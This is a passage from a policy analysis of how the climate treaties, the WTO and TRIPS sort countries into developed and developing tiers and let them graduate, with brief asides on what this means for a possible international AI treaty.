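Other governments had some reason to hesitate, because Kyoto allowed countries to sell unused emission allowances. The economies of former Soviet republics had shrunk in the 1990s, so a target at the 1992 level could have given Kazakhstan a large surplus to sell without making any cuts. Depledge (2009), in *The road less travelled*, attributes the difficulty of changing lists to onerous procedures, contentious politics and environmental concerns like this one. She still argues for easier rules, because new entrants would help bridge the divide between the two camps.

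Malta joined Annex I through a 2009 decision and Cyprus through a 2011 decision. Both had entered the European Union in 2004. Most of the other changes were administrative, such as replacing Czechoslovakia with its two successor states.

South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states never changed lists. The table shows economic output per person in each year's dollars, based on World Bank figures rounded to about the nearest thousand.

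| Country | Place on the lists | 1992 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Annexes I and II | $11,000 | $25,000 |
| Portugal | Annexes I and II | $11,000 | $29,000 |
| Turkey | Annex I; Annex II until 2001 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| South Korea | neither | $8,000 | $36,000 |
| Singapore | neither | $16,000 | $91,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | neither | $26,000 | $50,000 |

The drafters of the lists used OECD membership as a stand-in for wealth, and it was a poor one from the start. In 1992 Singapore and the Emirates were outside the OECD but richer than two of its members, Greece and Portugal. People usually say that the lists have gone out of date, and this is true of South Korea, which has since become richer than Greece and Portugal too. Its carbon dioxide emissions have risen from between 6 and 7 tonnes per person to about 11, while the EU's are now about 6. But the drafters did not provide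 for later changes in OECD membership, so South Korea's status stayed the same when it joined in 1996.

### Paris and the end of the emissions lists

At Durban in 2011, governments agreed to negotiate a new treaty "applicable to all", and at Warsaw in 2013 they invited every country to propose its own contribution. Before the Paris conference of December 2015, 147 parties had submitted contributions covering 86% of world emissions.

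That count comes from *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement* (2016) by Lavanya Rajamani, an Indian legal scholar who has written extensively on differential treatment and was on the UN secretariat's drafting team in Paris. She calls the result "bounded self-differentiation". Under the Paris Agreement, each party must submit a pledge every five years and take domestic measures aimed at achieving it. The EU and the small island states also wanted a duty to implement or achieve the pledge. The United States, China and India, which Kyoto had put in different tiers, opposed this, and the final text requires a serious effort but not success.

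The bounds are fairly loose. Each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last and to reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but the country itself first judges whether it does. Developed countries should set absolute targets for their whole economies, and developing countries are encouraged to move towards such targets over time.

The agreement nearly failed over that "should". The French hosts' final draft said that developed countries "shall" set absolute targets. President Obama's negotiators wanted a text he could accept without Senate approval, and a binding target would probably have ruled that out. Several developing countries threatened to reopen other compromises if anyone changed the word. After hurried talks, the secretariat declared "shall" a typographical error.

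The agreement keeps CBDR but adds the phrase "in the light of different national circumstances", which the United States and China had worked out in 2014. Rajamani reads this as making the principle dynamic, because a state's responsibilities change as its circumstances do. The parties also replaced the two groups' separate reporting systems with a common one, with flexibility for countries that lack the capacity.

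### Who pays

The rules on finance changed least. Developed countries "shall" provide money to developing ones, continuing their duties under the convention, while "other Parties" are encouraged to contribute voluntarily. The agreement defines neither "developed" nor "developing".

During the negotiations, some governments proposed extending the duty to pay to all countries "in a position to do so". Many developing countries strongly opposed the proposal. Rajamani explains that they expected it to lead to assessments of which countries could pay, and then to pressure on those judged able. They were in effect rejecting a criterion that, as they correctly understood, was meant to move countries out of the lower tier.

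The parties took much the same approach when they set a new finance goal in Baku in November 2024. The goal replaces the earlier $100 billion a year with at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". It encourages developing countries to contribute voluntarily and confirms that doing so does not affect their status. China or Saudi Arabia can therefore give money without legally becoming a donor. This probably makes it easier for them to give, but no amount of giving will move them to the developed-country tier. Developed countries accepted no individual shares and may count money from development banks that developing countries partly own. India's delegate called the sum an optical illusion after the chair had declared the goal adopted.

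A country's practice can differ greatly from its formal status under the climate convention. South Korea, for example, hosts and pays into the Green Climate Fund, the convention's main fund for developing countries, but as a non-Annex I country it is also formally eligible for the fund's money.

### The Court's opinion and the Antalya talks

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave its opinion on what states must do about climate change. Governments had given the court different views on whether and how obligations should differ between developed and developing countries. *Dynamic Differentiation and Common but Differentiated Responsibilities under the Paris Agreement* (Badanova, 2025) quotes Argentina, which held that the 1992 lists still determine which countries are developed, and South Africa, which thought more countries might come to identify themselves as developed. Japan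 called differentiation flexible and dynamic. The United States, Just Security reports, objected to having different obligations for the two groups.

The judges held that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static" and depends on its current circumstances. They described a spectrum from the most developed states, which have emitted heavily since the Industrial Revolution and have the means to make wide-ranging cuts, to the least developed countries, which have tiny past emissions and little capacity. The Court placed states that have advanced considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal, between the two. It added that the care legally required of states increases as they develop economically.

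This is gradual graduation, without a threshold. The Court also limited self-differentiation by rejecting the argument that countries may put whatever they like in their pledges. It held that the standard for judging a pledge varies with a state's past emissions and level of development. Both grounds of CBDR therefore affect what a state owes, including where the Paris Agreement lets states choose their own targets.

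Badanova objects that the Court did not explain who decides whether a state's status has changed. It might change when the parties amend a list, when the state declares itself developed, or automatically as it grows richer. The answer could affect reporting duties and access to funding. Developed countries must report every two years on the public finance they expect to provide, and on a dynamic reading that duty might extend to a state outside the annexes if it regularly gives money. Likewise, a country that had become poorer might claim access to the Green Climate Fund, which currently serves only non-Annex I countries. The opinion is advisory, so it cannot settle these points by itself. From the other side, the Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) questions how well the Court's approach deals with inequalities that colonial extraction created.

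The parties have not filled the gap. Their November 2026 conference in Antalya, where Turkey shared the presidency with Australia, ended without an overall agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the final draft, which had no clear language on curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. Many developing countries complained about the lack of progress on finance, including on a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change.

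In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the campaign group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for the collapse. They say many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weakness on finance. They also report that some island states and least developed countries sided with the EU on a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, while the Arab and African groups did not. The parties postponed guidance on what pledges should contain until their next session, and none of the adopted decisions that Chatterjee and Kung list is about which countries count as developed.

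### Did the lists fail, or did rich countries escape?

Many developed countries and some scholars hold that the fixed lists caused Kyoto to fail. Ott reports that before Paris, these governments argued that the division was outdated because many countries outside Annex I had become wealthier than some inside it and their emissions had grown quickly. In *The Opposite of Learning*, Depledge (2006) had already warned that the climate talks were ossifying, partly because of the entrenched division between North and South. The coverage figures fit this account, since Kyoto's second period covered around 15% of world emissions and the pledges that countries made before Paris covered 86%.

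The problem is that the parties dropped binding targets at the same time as the lists for emissions. Falkner (2016) credits Paris with ending more than twenty years of talks on mandatory cuts, which he calls a "misguided approach". Countries such as China and India, which opposed even a duty to achieve their own pledges, would presumably have refused binding targets with or without a list. The US Senate objected to the exemption of developing countries, but it also feared the cost. The United States has now left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, although every party to it chooses its own target. The lists gave American opponents their best argument and probably made a compromise harder, but a sensible graduation clause seems unlikely to have kept the United States in Kyoto.

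On the other reading, self-differentiation let rich states avoid responsibility for the harm they had caused. Before Paris, China, India and their allies in the group of "like-minded developing countries" argued that Annex I states had caused the problem, had far more money to deal with it and had mostly failed to do their part. On this view, those states failed to lead and then complained that others were not acting. Rajamani supports part of the argument, finding that self-chosen pledges respect countries' circumstances and capabilities but leave "little room" for matching commitments to responsibility for harm.

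It is less clear that developed countries had a recognized debt for past emissions to escape. The United States had disclaimed liability at Rio, and Kyoto's negotiators did not calculate its targets from past emissions. If they had, Australia would probably not have received an increase. Developing countries did have an agreement that the listed states had to act first, and in Paris they gave up most of it for emissions. In return they kept a binding promise of finance that specifies no amount for any country.

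The parties could have made the emissions rules equal by extending binding targets to the countries without them, as the US Senate demanded, or by releasing the countries that had them. They chose the second, and every state now has the freedom from binding targets that Kyoto gave only to developing countries.

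## The World Trade Organization: developing-country status by self-declaration

The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members negotiate common rules on tariffs, subsidies and product standards, has no definition of "developed" or "developing" countries. Members "announce for themselves" which they are, according to a WTO guide. Under the climate convention, by contrast, a country kept its place on the lists until the other parties agreed to move it. WTO members can object when a country relies on a particular provision for developing countries, but *Who Are the Developing Countries in the WTO?* (Cui, 2008) points out that no procedure exists for deciding who belongs in the group. For the least developed countries, the WTO uses the United Nations list instead of self-declaration.

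Self-declaration can work here only because the lower tier has the lighter duties. If an AI treaty let states place themselves in the tier with wider permissions, every state that wanted to train frontier systems would do so, and the limit would apply only to states that had no plans to exceed it.

### What the status gives

Special and differential treatment includes lighter obligations, more time to meet obligations, and technical help. The limits on farm support are a typical example of lighter obligations. Developed members may give farmers certain trade-distorting subsidies worth up to 5% of the value of production without having to cut them, while most developing members may give up to 10%. China had to accept a limit of 8.5% when it joined in 2001.

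Hu (2019), in *China as a WTO developing member, is it a problem?*, counts 155 such provisions. Many are weaker than they sound, because they oblige richer members only to make an effort. Developing-country status also does not entitle a country to lower tariffs abroad, since each importing country decides which developing countries receive its preferences.

### An expectation without a test

The idea that countries should eventually leave the lower tier is older than the WTO. In 1979 the members of its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), adopted a decision usually called the Enabling Clause. The decision, GATT's *Differential and More Favourable Treatment Reciprocity and Fuller Participation of Developing Countries* (1979), allowed members to treat developing countries better than others, despite the basic rule that every member must receive the same terms. In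 return, developing countries expected to become more able to make concessions as their economies grew, and then to take on more of the ordinary obligations.

Trade lawyers call that passage a graduation clause, but it sets no income level or date for graduation and gives nobody the authority to judge whether a country has developed enough. A government can therefore fully accept the principle and still maintain, year after year, that it is not ready to graduate.

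Most have done so. The WTO's *Developing Members* page lists 90 members in that group, among them Singapore, South Korea, Israel and Qatar.

### The American criteria

In January 2019 the United States tried to add the missing test for developing-country status. In *An Undifferentiated WTO* (2019), it complained that "all the rules apply to a few", while self-declared developing countries followed only some of them. As a result, it argued, every negotiation was about setting high standards for a minority and exempting the rest. Most of the paper is data on how far developing countries had diverged economically. China's economy was 5.4 times the size of all the least developed countries' economies combined in 1995, and 11 times by 2017. China had also risen from thirteenth to first among exporters of high-technology goods. Singapore's income per head, adjusted for local prices, was more than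 double the OECD average.

A draft decision followed on 15 February. Miles (2019), in *US drafts WTO reform to halt handouts for big and rich states*, expected China, India and others to resist it. In November the Americans revised the draft, adding three-year tests so that one unusual year would not change a country's status. Under the revised text, the United States' *Procedures to Strengthen the Negotiating Function of the WTO* (2019), a member would lose special treatment in current and future negotiations if it met any one of four conditions:

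- it belongs to the OECD or has begun the process of joining;
- it belongs to the G20, a group of large economies;
- the World Bank has classified it as "high income" for three years running;
- it has accounted for at least 0.5% of world trade in goods for three years running.

The draft would have left existing agreements unchanged, and a member could still have asked for help with "particular needs". It had no clause to restore a country's eligibility for special treatment if its income or trade later fell.

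A note by the South Centre (2019), an organisation of developing countries, names 34 developing members that the February version would have excluded. They include Antigua and Barbuda, because it is rich, and India, because it is large. The Philippines seems to be listed by mistake, since its share of world trade in the centre's own table is 0.45%, below the threshold, and it meets none of the other conditions.

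That mixture was the proposal's weak point. The Permanent Mission of India told the other members that India's income was less than $2,500 a head, and the American figure was perhaps 25 times higher. A test of income alone would have moved Singapore, South Korea and the Gulf states out of the developing-country class and left India in it. A big exporter's subsidies hurt other countries more than a small one's, so size is a reason to ask more of India in particular negotiations, but it is a poor reason to put India in the same class as the United States.

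### The reply

According to *WTO Reform*, the African Group had already called graduation proposals "divisive and unlikely to yield results" on 4 February. Two weeks later China, India, South Africa and Venezuela submitted a long reply, and by March six more countries had joined them. In the February text, reproduced in Raja's *The continued relevance of S&DT in favour of South countries* (2019), the four governments argued that existing special treatment was a product of negotiation and compromise, not a gift. India later put this more strongly in its Permanent Mission's *General Council Meeting* (2020), calling special treatment a "treaty-embedded right" that developing countries had made concessions to obtain.

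They also argued that per-head figures should have top priority in judging a country's development, and that in many cases the gap with rich countries had widened. Between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s, the difference in output per head between the United States and each of Brazil, China, India and Indonesia grew by at least 71%. But the absolute gap can widen even while a poor country catches up in relative terms. If a poor country goes from $1,000 a head to $8,000 while a rich one goes from $30,000 to $55,000, the gap widens from $29,000 to $47,000, but the rich country goes from being 30 times richer to about 7 times richer. The Americans had been equally selective in comparing China with sub-Saharan Africa.

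The reply is stronger on the advantages rich countries had kept for themselves. In 2016 American farm support came to $60,586 per farmer, against $863 in China and $227 in India. The four governments said developed members had negotiated flexibilities in areas that mattered to them, and called this special treatment in reverse. The reply is also strong on capacity, since many developing members have few trade negotiators and weak coordination between ministries.

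But the reply contains very little about Singapore or Qatar. It defends self-declaration as a principle mostly with evidence about countries as poor as India, although the principle also covers countries richer than most of Europe.

The WTO normally decides by consensus, so any country that the United States wanted to reclassify could block the decision, and self-declaration survived. According to the Institute for International Trade (2021), by December 2020 the United States and China had set out the same positions nine times in the General Council, the body that runs the WTO between ministerial meetings.

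### Giving up the claim and keeping the name

The United States made more progress by dealing with countries individually. In March 2019 President Bolsonaro agreed at the White House that Brazil would begin to forgo special treatment in WTO negotiations, and President Trump supported Brazil's bid to join the OECD. In July Trump threatened to stop treating some self-declared developing countries as developing if the WTO had made no progress within 90 days. In October, as that deadline ran out, South Korea announced that it would not ask for special treatment in future talks. Singapore took the same position for current and future talks.

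None of the three declared itself developed or gave up what it already had. For this reason, Drishti IAS, an Indian coaching company for civil service candidates, recommends South Korea's approach to other countries.

China did much the same on 23 September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced at the United Nations that it would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. China remained a developing country in the WTO, although many people took the announcement to mean otherwise. Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025) quotes the Chinese envoy Li Yihong, who told reporters the next day that China's status was unchanged in the WTO and everywhere else, and that it kept its rights under existing agreements. She added that China would keep defending other developing countries' right to ask for special treatment.

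The written version, a position paper quoted by Kanth (2025) in *Trade*, is narrower still. In it, China also kept any solutions already agreed with other members in ongoing talks. On fishing subsidies, China offered to forgo special treatment in the final package only if members properly addressed its "core concerns".

The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, called the announcement "a pivotal moment". Several negotiators told Kanth that it might not mean much, because the WTO was negotiating so little. In *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, an analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, Lenk thinks that China gave up a tactical advantage, since it can no longer demand softer terms for its farmers and industries in new agreements. He notes, though, that people disagree about whether such demands had ever changed a negotiation's outcome.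 In return, China could ease Western criticism without leaving the developing countries' camp. Third World Network reports that the American delegation still raised sharp concerns about the decision in the General Council two weeks later.

China's promise hardly counts as graduation, because China met no stated standard, no other body judged its case, and it is unclear whether anyone could hold it to the promise. The episode suggests that a government will give up the benefits of a tier more readily than the name, particularly when the name brings it allies.

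### Categories A, B and C

Two WTO agreements avoid most of this quarrel. In the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which is meant to speed goods through customs and came into force in February 2017, developing countries do not have to agree on who is developed enough to comply. Each of them sorts the agreement's provisions into three categories:

- Category A: the country applies the provision from the start.
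- Category B: it applies the provision after a transition period that it chooses.
- Category C: it also chooses a transition period, but needs outside help to build the capacity to comply.

The categories therefore classify duties, and one country can have duties in each. China put 94% of the provisions in Category A, four provisions in B and none in C. A richer country has fewer provisions to put in Category C, and no one has to humiliate it by publicly declaring it richer.

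Rajamani's phrase for the Paris Agreement, "bounded self-differentiation", fits here too, but the bounds are much tighter. A government chooses when to apply the provisions, rather than how much to do as under Paris, and by the end nearly all members should be applying the same ones.

Implementation of the Trade Facilitation Agreement has progressed fairly steadily. In June 2018, the implementation rate was 60.4% for all members, 59.1% for developing members and 21.6% for the least developed, according to tralac's *WTO members take stock of progress on implementing Trade Facilitation Agreement*. By June 2026, the overall rate was 89% and 23 members had put around 160 measures into effect early, according to Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026). The least developed countries had reached 72.3% by 20 November 2026, according to the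 WTO database. Under their own timetables, they would reach 87.3% by the end of 2031 and 94.6% by 2050.

These percentages show how many commitments have fallen due according to governments' own notifications, not how quickly lorries cross borders. Governments have also used the agreement's flexibility, filing 364 requests for more time by early 2026, three-quarters of them for Category C measures (Freight News, *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement*, 2026). About a third of all Category C measures fall due between 2026 and 2030. These measures depend on aid, which donors give on terms they agree with each recipient. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the agreement has no fund financed by assessed contributions, and several delegations have called for funding to continue.

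The agreement was also easier to implement than most, because faster customs clearance helps the country that introduces it and so gives its finance ministry its own reasons to finish the list. A state that had to open its data centres to foreign inspectors would see a smaller direct benefit, and might leave that duty in Category C for a long time.

### A threshold of $1,000 a head

The WTO's subsidies agreement contains a real exit criterion. It prohibits export subsidies, which a government pays on condition that the recipient sells abroad, but it gave most developing countries eight years from 1 January 1995 to phase theirs out. The least developed countries are exempt. Other poor countries on a list, 21 of them by 2013, are exempt until their income per head reaches $1,000.

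The original text did not say how to measure the $1,000 threshold. Ministers settled this at Doha in the WTO's *Implementation-related Issues and Concerns* (2001). A country leaves the list when its income per head has reached $1,000 in constant 1990 dollars for three years in a row, and returns if its income later falls below that level. The ministers also decided that if the subsidies committee could not agree on a method of calculation by 1 January 2003, the chairman's proposal would apply automatically. It did, and the WTO secretariat has used it to update the figures since.

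The secretariat fixes each country's income for the 1990s and then multiplies by real growth per head, one year at a time:

income this year = income last year × (1 + real growth per head).

India's GNP per capita under this method was $871 in 2009, $926 in 2010 (growth of about 6.3%) and $966 in 2011 (growth of 4.3%). In current dollars it was already $1,521 in 2011, but most of the difference reflects inflation and exchange rates, which the method is designed to remove. The figures below come from the WTO's *Updating GNP per capita for Members listed in Annex VII(b)* (2013).

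| Country | 2009 (1990 dollars) | 2010 (1990 dollars) | 2011 (1990 dollars) | 2011 (current dollars) | Exempt in 2013? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1,023 | 1,041 | 1,066 | 2,930 | no |
| Sri Lanka | 989 | 1,039 | 1,153 | 2,805 | yes |
| Guyana | 1,003 | 1,013 | 928 | 3,246 | yes |
| India | 871 | 926 | 966 | 1,521 | yes |

Sri Lanka had only two years above the line. Guyana had two and then slipped below it, so its count started again.

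Graduation requires no vote, and the country concerned cannot refuse it. The results are much better than under the Montreal Protocol or the climate convention. According to figures in *Leveling the Playing Field* (Dhingra and Meyer 2021), twelve of the 21 countries had crossed the threshold by 2017. India was the twelfth, at the end of 2016.

India did not stop subsidising its exporters. In 2015, when it should have been preparing to wind the payments down, it created a large new scheme that gave exporters credits worth up to 5% of the value of their goods. The United States brought a case in 2018. India accepted that it had graduated but claimed that the eight-year phase-out began only at graduation and would last until 2025. Egypt and Sri Lanka supported India, arguing that richer developing countries had been given eight years to adjust, while poorer ones would have to stop immediately.

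In October 2019 the WTO panel held that the eight years had started in 1995 for every country and had ended in 2003. The wording left little room for any other reading, and India had by then been exempt for 22 years. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *India-Export-Related Measures* (2019) welcomed the ruling as confirmation that transitional treatment is temporary. Still, Egypt and Sri Lanka had identified a real flaw. A country cannot know years ahead when it will cross an income threshold, and an exemption that ends all at once gives it a reason to resist at that point. The drafters could easily have included a short phase-out after graduation.

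The threshold had worked as its drafters intended, but the ruling changed less than it should have. India appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because the United States, the complainant, had been blocking appointments to the body. The ruling therefore had no binding force.

### Yaoundé and the reform talks

At their March 2026 meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ministers took one decision on special treatment, which members had already approved in Geneva. Its stated aim is to make the existing provisions for developing countries in the agreements on food safety and on technical standards for products "precise, effective and operational". Developing countries had waited a long time for such a decision. At Doha in 2001, ministers had specified that a "longer time-frame for compliance" with a new food-safety measure normally meant at least six months, and had asked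 a committee to recommend by July 2002 which special provisions should become mandatory. The Yaoundé decision covers how members apply special treatment and does not change self-declaration.

The wider reform was less successful because the conference ran out of time, mainly due to a dispute over customs duties on digital transmissions. Ministers sent a draft declaration on reform back to Geneva, and the chair's summary, in the Geneva Trade Platform's *MC14 Reactions* (2026), recommended that the General Council adopt it in May. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) reports that the draft covers special treatment, decision-making and fair competition, but leaves substantive recommendations to the next ministerial conference. Adopting it would therefore not change who may claim to be developing. India, South Africa and Oman had objected to the process, warning that talks in small groups would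 sideline developing countries. India was also asking for a 25-year transition period in the fisheries talks.

The United States, which started the argument in 2019, has lost interest in settling it at the WTO. In April 2026 its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, wrote that the need for consensus made meaningful reform unlikely and that the United States would pursue its aims through regional and bilateral deals, or alone if necessary.

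## Patent rules for the poorest countries: extended deadlines and promised technology

The WTO's Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) gave poorer members extra time to comply, as several other WTO agreements do, and also promised technology to the poorest. The agreement, which governments concluded in 1994, sets minimum standards for patents, copyright and trademarks that members must write into their own laws. Until then, a country could decide whether to grant patents on medicines, and many developing countries did not. A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention, normally for 20 years, so TRIPS mostly required countries that invent little to pay for other people's inventions.

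In return, developing countries received transition periods, with the longest for LDCs. Article 66.2 also requires developed countries to give their own firms and institutions incentives to transfer technology to LDCs, to help them build "a sound and viable technological base". The transition periods for other developing countries ended on schedule, but WTO members have repeatedly extended those for LDCs. It is hard to tell how much technology has been transferred because of Article 66.2.

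### Two clocks

The WTO's TRIPS agreement took effect on 1 January 1995. It gave every member a year to comply and developing countries four more. A developing country that did not yet allow product patents in some field, such as medicines, could wait another five years to introduce them. Least developed countries had until 2006 to apply all but the basic rules against discrimination.

| Who and what | First deadline | Later deadlines |
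|---|---|---|
| Developing countries, most duties | 1 January 2000 | none |
| Developing countries, product patents in new fields | 1 January 2005 | none |
| LDCs, most duties | 1 January 2006 | 2013, 2021, now 1 July 2034 |
| LDCs, patents and test data for medicines | 1 January 2006 | 2016, now 1 January 2033 |

India used its full delay. Its Patents Act of 1970 allowed patents on processes for making medicines but not on the medicines themselves, so a company could legally copy a medicine by making it a different way. Indian firms became very good at this. In 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered a year of HIV treatment for about $350, when the patented versions cost more than $10,000. The Indian government introduced product patents by ordinance in time for its deadline of 1 January 2005, and parliament confirmed them that spring.

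The delay was shorter than it looks because of the "mailbox" rule. From 1995, any country that did not grant patents on medicines or farm chemicals had to accept applications for them and hold them until its transition period ended. It then had to judge each application as of the original filing date, and any patent lasted for the rest of the 20-year term, counted from filing. A company that applied in India in January 1997 could receive a patent in 2005 or later that lasted until January 2017. If its drug reached the Indian market before the patent office had decided, the company could also claim up to five years of exclusive sales, provided it already had a patent and marketing approval in another member country. India was slow to set up its mailbox and lost a WTO case over it to the United States in 1997.

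India met the deadline but used the flexibility that TRIPS allowed. Under section 3(d) of the amended act, a new form of a known substance gets no patent unless it works better, and in 2013 the Supreme Court relied on this rule to reject Novartis's application for the cancer drug Glivec. Companies that had already invested in copying a drug whose patent application was in the mailbox could keep making it if they paid a royalty.

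The LDCs' separate exemption for medicines arose from the same HIV crisis. Ministers agreed at Doha in 2001 that LDCs need not protect patents on medicines until 2016, and in November 2015 members extended the exemption to 2033. Health programmes in LDCs can therefore keep buying cheap generic drugs and local manufacturers can keep making them, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *World’s poorest countries don’t need to protect drug patents until 2033* explains.

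This exemption now looks redundant, since the general one also covers medicines and lasts eighteen months longer. An LDC still needs separate relief from the mailbox and exclusive-sales rules, which apply despite the transition periods. In 2002 members waived only the exclusive-sales rule, but the 2015 deal also covered the mailbox. *LDC Pharma IP Waiver Until 2033 Approved By WTO TRIPS Council* (Saez, 2015) reports that one LDC negotiator described this as an improvement. Without a mailbox, an LDC has no backlog of old applications when its exemption ends.

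### Why only one clock stopped

The final TRIPS text gave both developing countries and LDCs an initial transition period automatically, but only LDCs could extend theirs. UNCTAD's *Transitional Periods*, a commentary on the text, shows that this was still undecided in 1990. One proposal would have let both groups ask for more time. A stricter one would have made even the initial delay depend on a committee's approval and given LDCs no way to extend it. The United States favoured a system of "pipeline protection" that would have ruled out any delay for patents already granted abroad.

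A developing country that wanted more time after 2005 would have needed a waiver from the whole WTO membership. An LDC also has to ask, but under Article 66.1 the TRIPS Council, the WTO body in charge of the agreement, "shall" grant an extension when an LDC gives reasons for one. Each period ends on its set date if members do nothing, though refusing an LDC outright would probably breach the treaty.

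Money also mattered, because India and Brazil had large markets and India had an industry that competed with Western drug companies. *Least-developed countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Caminero, 2018), a paper by two members of the WTO's staff, notes that the demand for stronger patents was originally aimed at the large developing countries. An LDC that copies a medicine costs its inventor very little. The large countries had also received something in return for accepting their deadline. UNCTAD describes a link in the negotiations between the delay in product patents and the rich countries' quotas on imported textiles, which were due to end on the same day in 2005. If the large countries had asked for more time on medicines, importing countries could have used that as an excuse to keep their textile quotas longer.

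The word "shall" guarantees LDCs an extension but not its length, and they have never got the length they wanted. During the original negotiations, they asked for an exemption for as long as they remained LDCs. In 2015 they asked for much the same for medicines, with the European Union's support. The United States objected to an unlimited term, arguing that LDCs could always ask for more time later, and after two weeks of talks the LDCs accepted a 17-year extension.

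In October 2020 Chad, on behalf of the LDCs, asked for a general exemption lasting until 12 years after each country graduated. The WTO's *Extension of the Transition Period Under Article 66.1* (2021) extends the transition period to 1 July 2034 or until a country leaves the LDC list, whichever comes first. Kanth (2021), in *LDCs obtain 13 year TRIPS transition period, but nothing on post-graduation*, reports that the United States, the EU, Switzerland, Japan, Britain and the WTO director-general's office pressed the LDCs to drop the 12 years. The South Centre (2021) regretted that the scope and duration fell short of the request. OECD Development Matters' *Least Developed Countries have 13 years to meet global trade rules* (2021) calls the successive extensions "impractically short".

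That seems a little harsh for a 13-year extension, after earlier ones of seven and a half and eight years. Watal and Caminero observe that each renewal has brought the LDCs closer to the open-ended exemption they first asked for. Repeated extensions still leave them worse off than a permanent exemption would, because richer members can ask for something each time. In 2005, for example, LDCs had to promise not to weaken their existing patent protection. The 2021 text only records their "determination to preserve and continue" their progress.

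### The promise in Article 66.2

Bangladesh, speaking for the LDCs in November 1989, asked for exemptions, technical help and effective transfer of technology. Brazil wanted patent owners themselves to be required to transfer technology to the countries that protected their patents. Negotiators did not accept Brazil's proposal, and the LDCs received Article 66.2 instead.

The duty is binding and has no end date, but it is narrow. Developed countries must provide incentives to enterprises and institutions in their own territory to encourage technology transfer to LDCs that belong to the WTO. They do not have to transfer technology themselves or make sure that anyone else does. The agreement does not define "technology transfer", "incentives" or "developed country", and it sets no amount.

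Nobody raised the duty in the TRIPS Council for nearly three years, until Bangladesh mentioned it in September 1997. Haiti asked for information at the end of 1998, and the first reports arrived in 1999. Zambia's delegate, Edward Chisanga, pushed hardest and wanted each developed country to name the specific law or policy through which it met the duty. The United States answered that a country already complying did not need to do anything new. In February 2003 the council agreed on a reporting system, with a full report every third year and updates in between.

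Zambia also linked the deadline to the promised technology. It argued in 2001 that if Article 66.2 was not producing a technological base, LDCs might be unable to apply TRIPS by 2006 and would need more time. The later extensions mention the need for such a base among their reasons. But TRIPS has nothing like the Montreal Protocol's temporary protection for developing countries that cannot comply because they did not receive promised help. An LDC's exemption ends when it graduates, whether or not it has received any technology.

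### What Suerie Moon counted

The reports allow a partial check on whether the rich countries met their obligation. In *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, Moon (2008) read all 56 reports submitted from 1999 to 2007, about 830 pages from 21 countries and the European Communities. Moon examined whether the duty had led governments to offer incentives that they would not have offered anyway, but did not try to measure how much technology had been transferred.

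Moon recorded who had submitted each report and when. For each programme in a report, Moon recorded any stated funding, the target countries and whether these were LDCs and WTO members, whether the programme was technical, and whether it involved a transfer of skills, knowledge or technology. A programme counted as technology transfer only if it was technical and involved such a transfer.

Moon used a generous definition, taken from New Zealand's reports, that included training, education and know-how as well as equipment and designs. Scholarships in technical fields and risk insurance for technology firms investing in LDCs both counted. Australia's roughly $300 million for better governance in LDCs was harder to classify because its report named no technical component. British grants for research into neglected diseases were technical, but Britain's report did not explain whether any skills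 or knowledge would reach an LDC.

| Programmes reported, 1999–2007 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 292 | 100% |
| Aimed at LDCs in the WTO | 90 | 31% |
| Aimed at LDCs in the WTO and involving technology transfer | 64 | 22% |
| Aimed at any LDCs | 116 | 40% |
| Aimed at any LDCs and involving technology transfer | 84 | 29% |

Of the 292 programmes that governments reported, 228 were not, as described, technology transfer aimed at the least developed countries (LDCs), which Article 66.2 covers. Spain reported giving a database of Spanish-language patents to Latin American countries, none of them LDCs. Germany described an investment scheme that offered LDCs no disadvantages and no "special advantages". Ireland said it was not involved in technology transfer at all, but argued that its aid for basic needs helped countries benefit from technology transferred by others. Only Sweden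 claimed that Article 66.2 was the reason for a particular programme.

Reporting was also patchy. Of the OECD's 30 members, 21 had reported at least once, and the EU's reports arguably covered another four or five. No government reported in all nine years, and a third of those that ever reported did so in four or fewer.

The 22% is a share of programmes, so a large fund and a two-day course count the same. Moon could not weight them by money, because only half had any funding figure and many of those figures covered whole aid budgets. Coding the programmes also required judgment, since the reports had no common format. The definition is probably too broad, because it included support for primary schools and training in how to run a patent office. Carlos Correa, an Argentine legal scholar who had examined the 2006 reports with a stricter definition, concluded that developed countries had generally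 failed to meet the duty.

The figure may also be too low. Watal and Caminero found Finnish, Japanese, European and Canadian programmes of the right kind that the reports omitted or described in little detail, although Moon had assumed that governments would overstate their own efforts. Moon's count of 90 also leaves out regional programmes that may have reached LDCs along with their neighbours. The EU has argued that many programmes are regional and that the LDC part cannot sensibly be separated out.

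Even a higher share would not have shown which programmes exist because of TRIPS, since there is no record of what governments did before 1995. Moon thought many of the programmes looked like ordinary development aid, and called the evidence "not promising".

### More programmes and the same complaint

The reports have since become longer and better organised. Watal and Caminero calculated that the council would have received 490 reports from 2003 to 2016 if every developed country, including each EU member, had reported every year, but it received 239. They sorted the contents into sixteen fields and found activities as varied as support for elections in Zambia, highway administration in Malawi and working conditions in Cambodian clothing factories. Those may all be good uses of aid, but they are hard to see as incentives for technology transfer.

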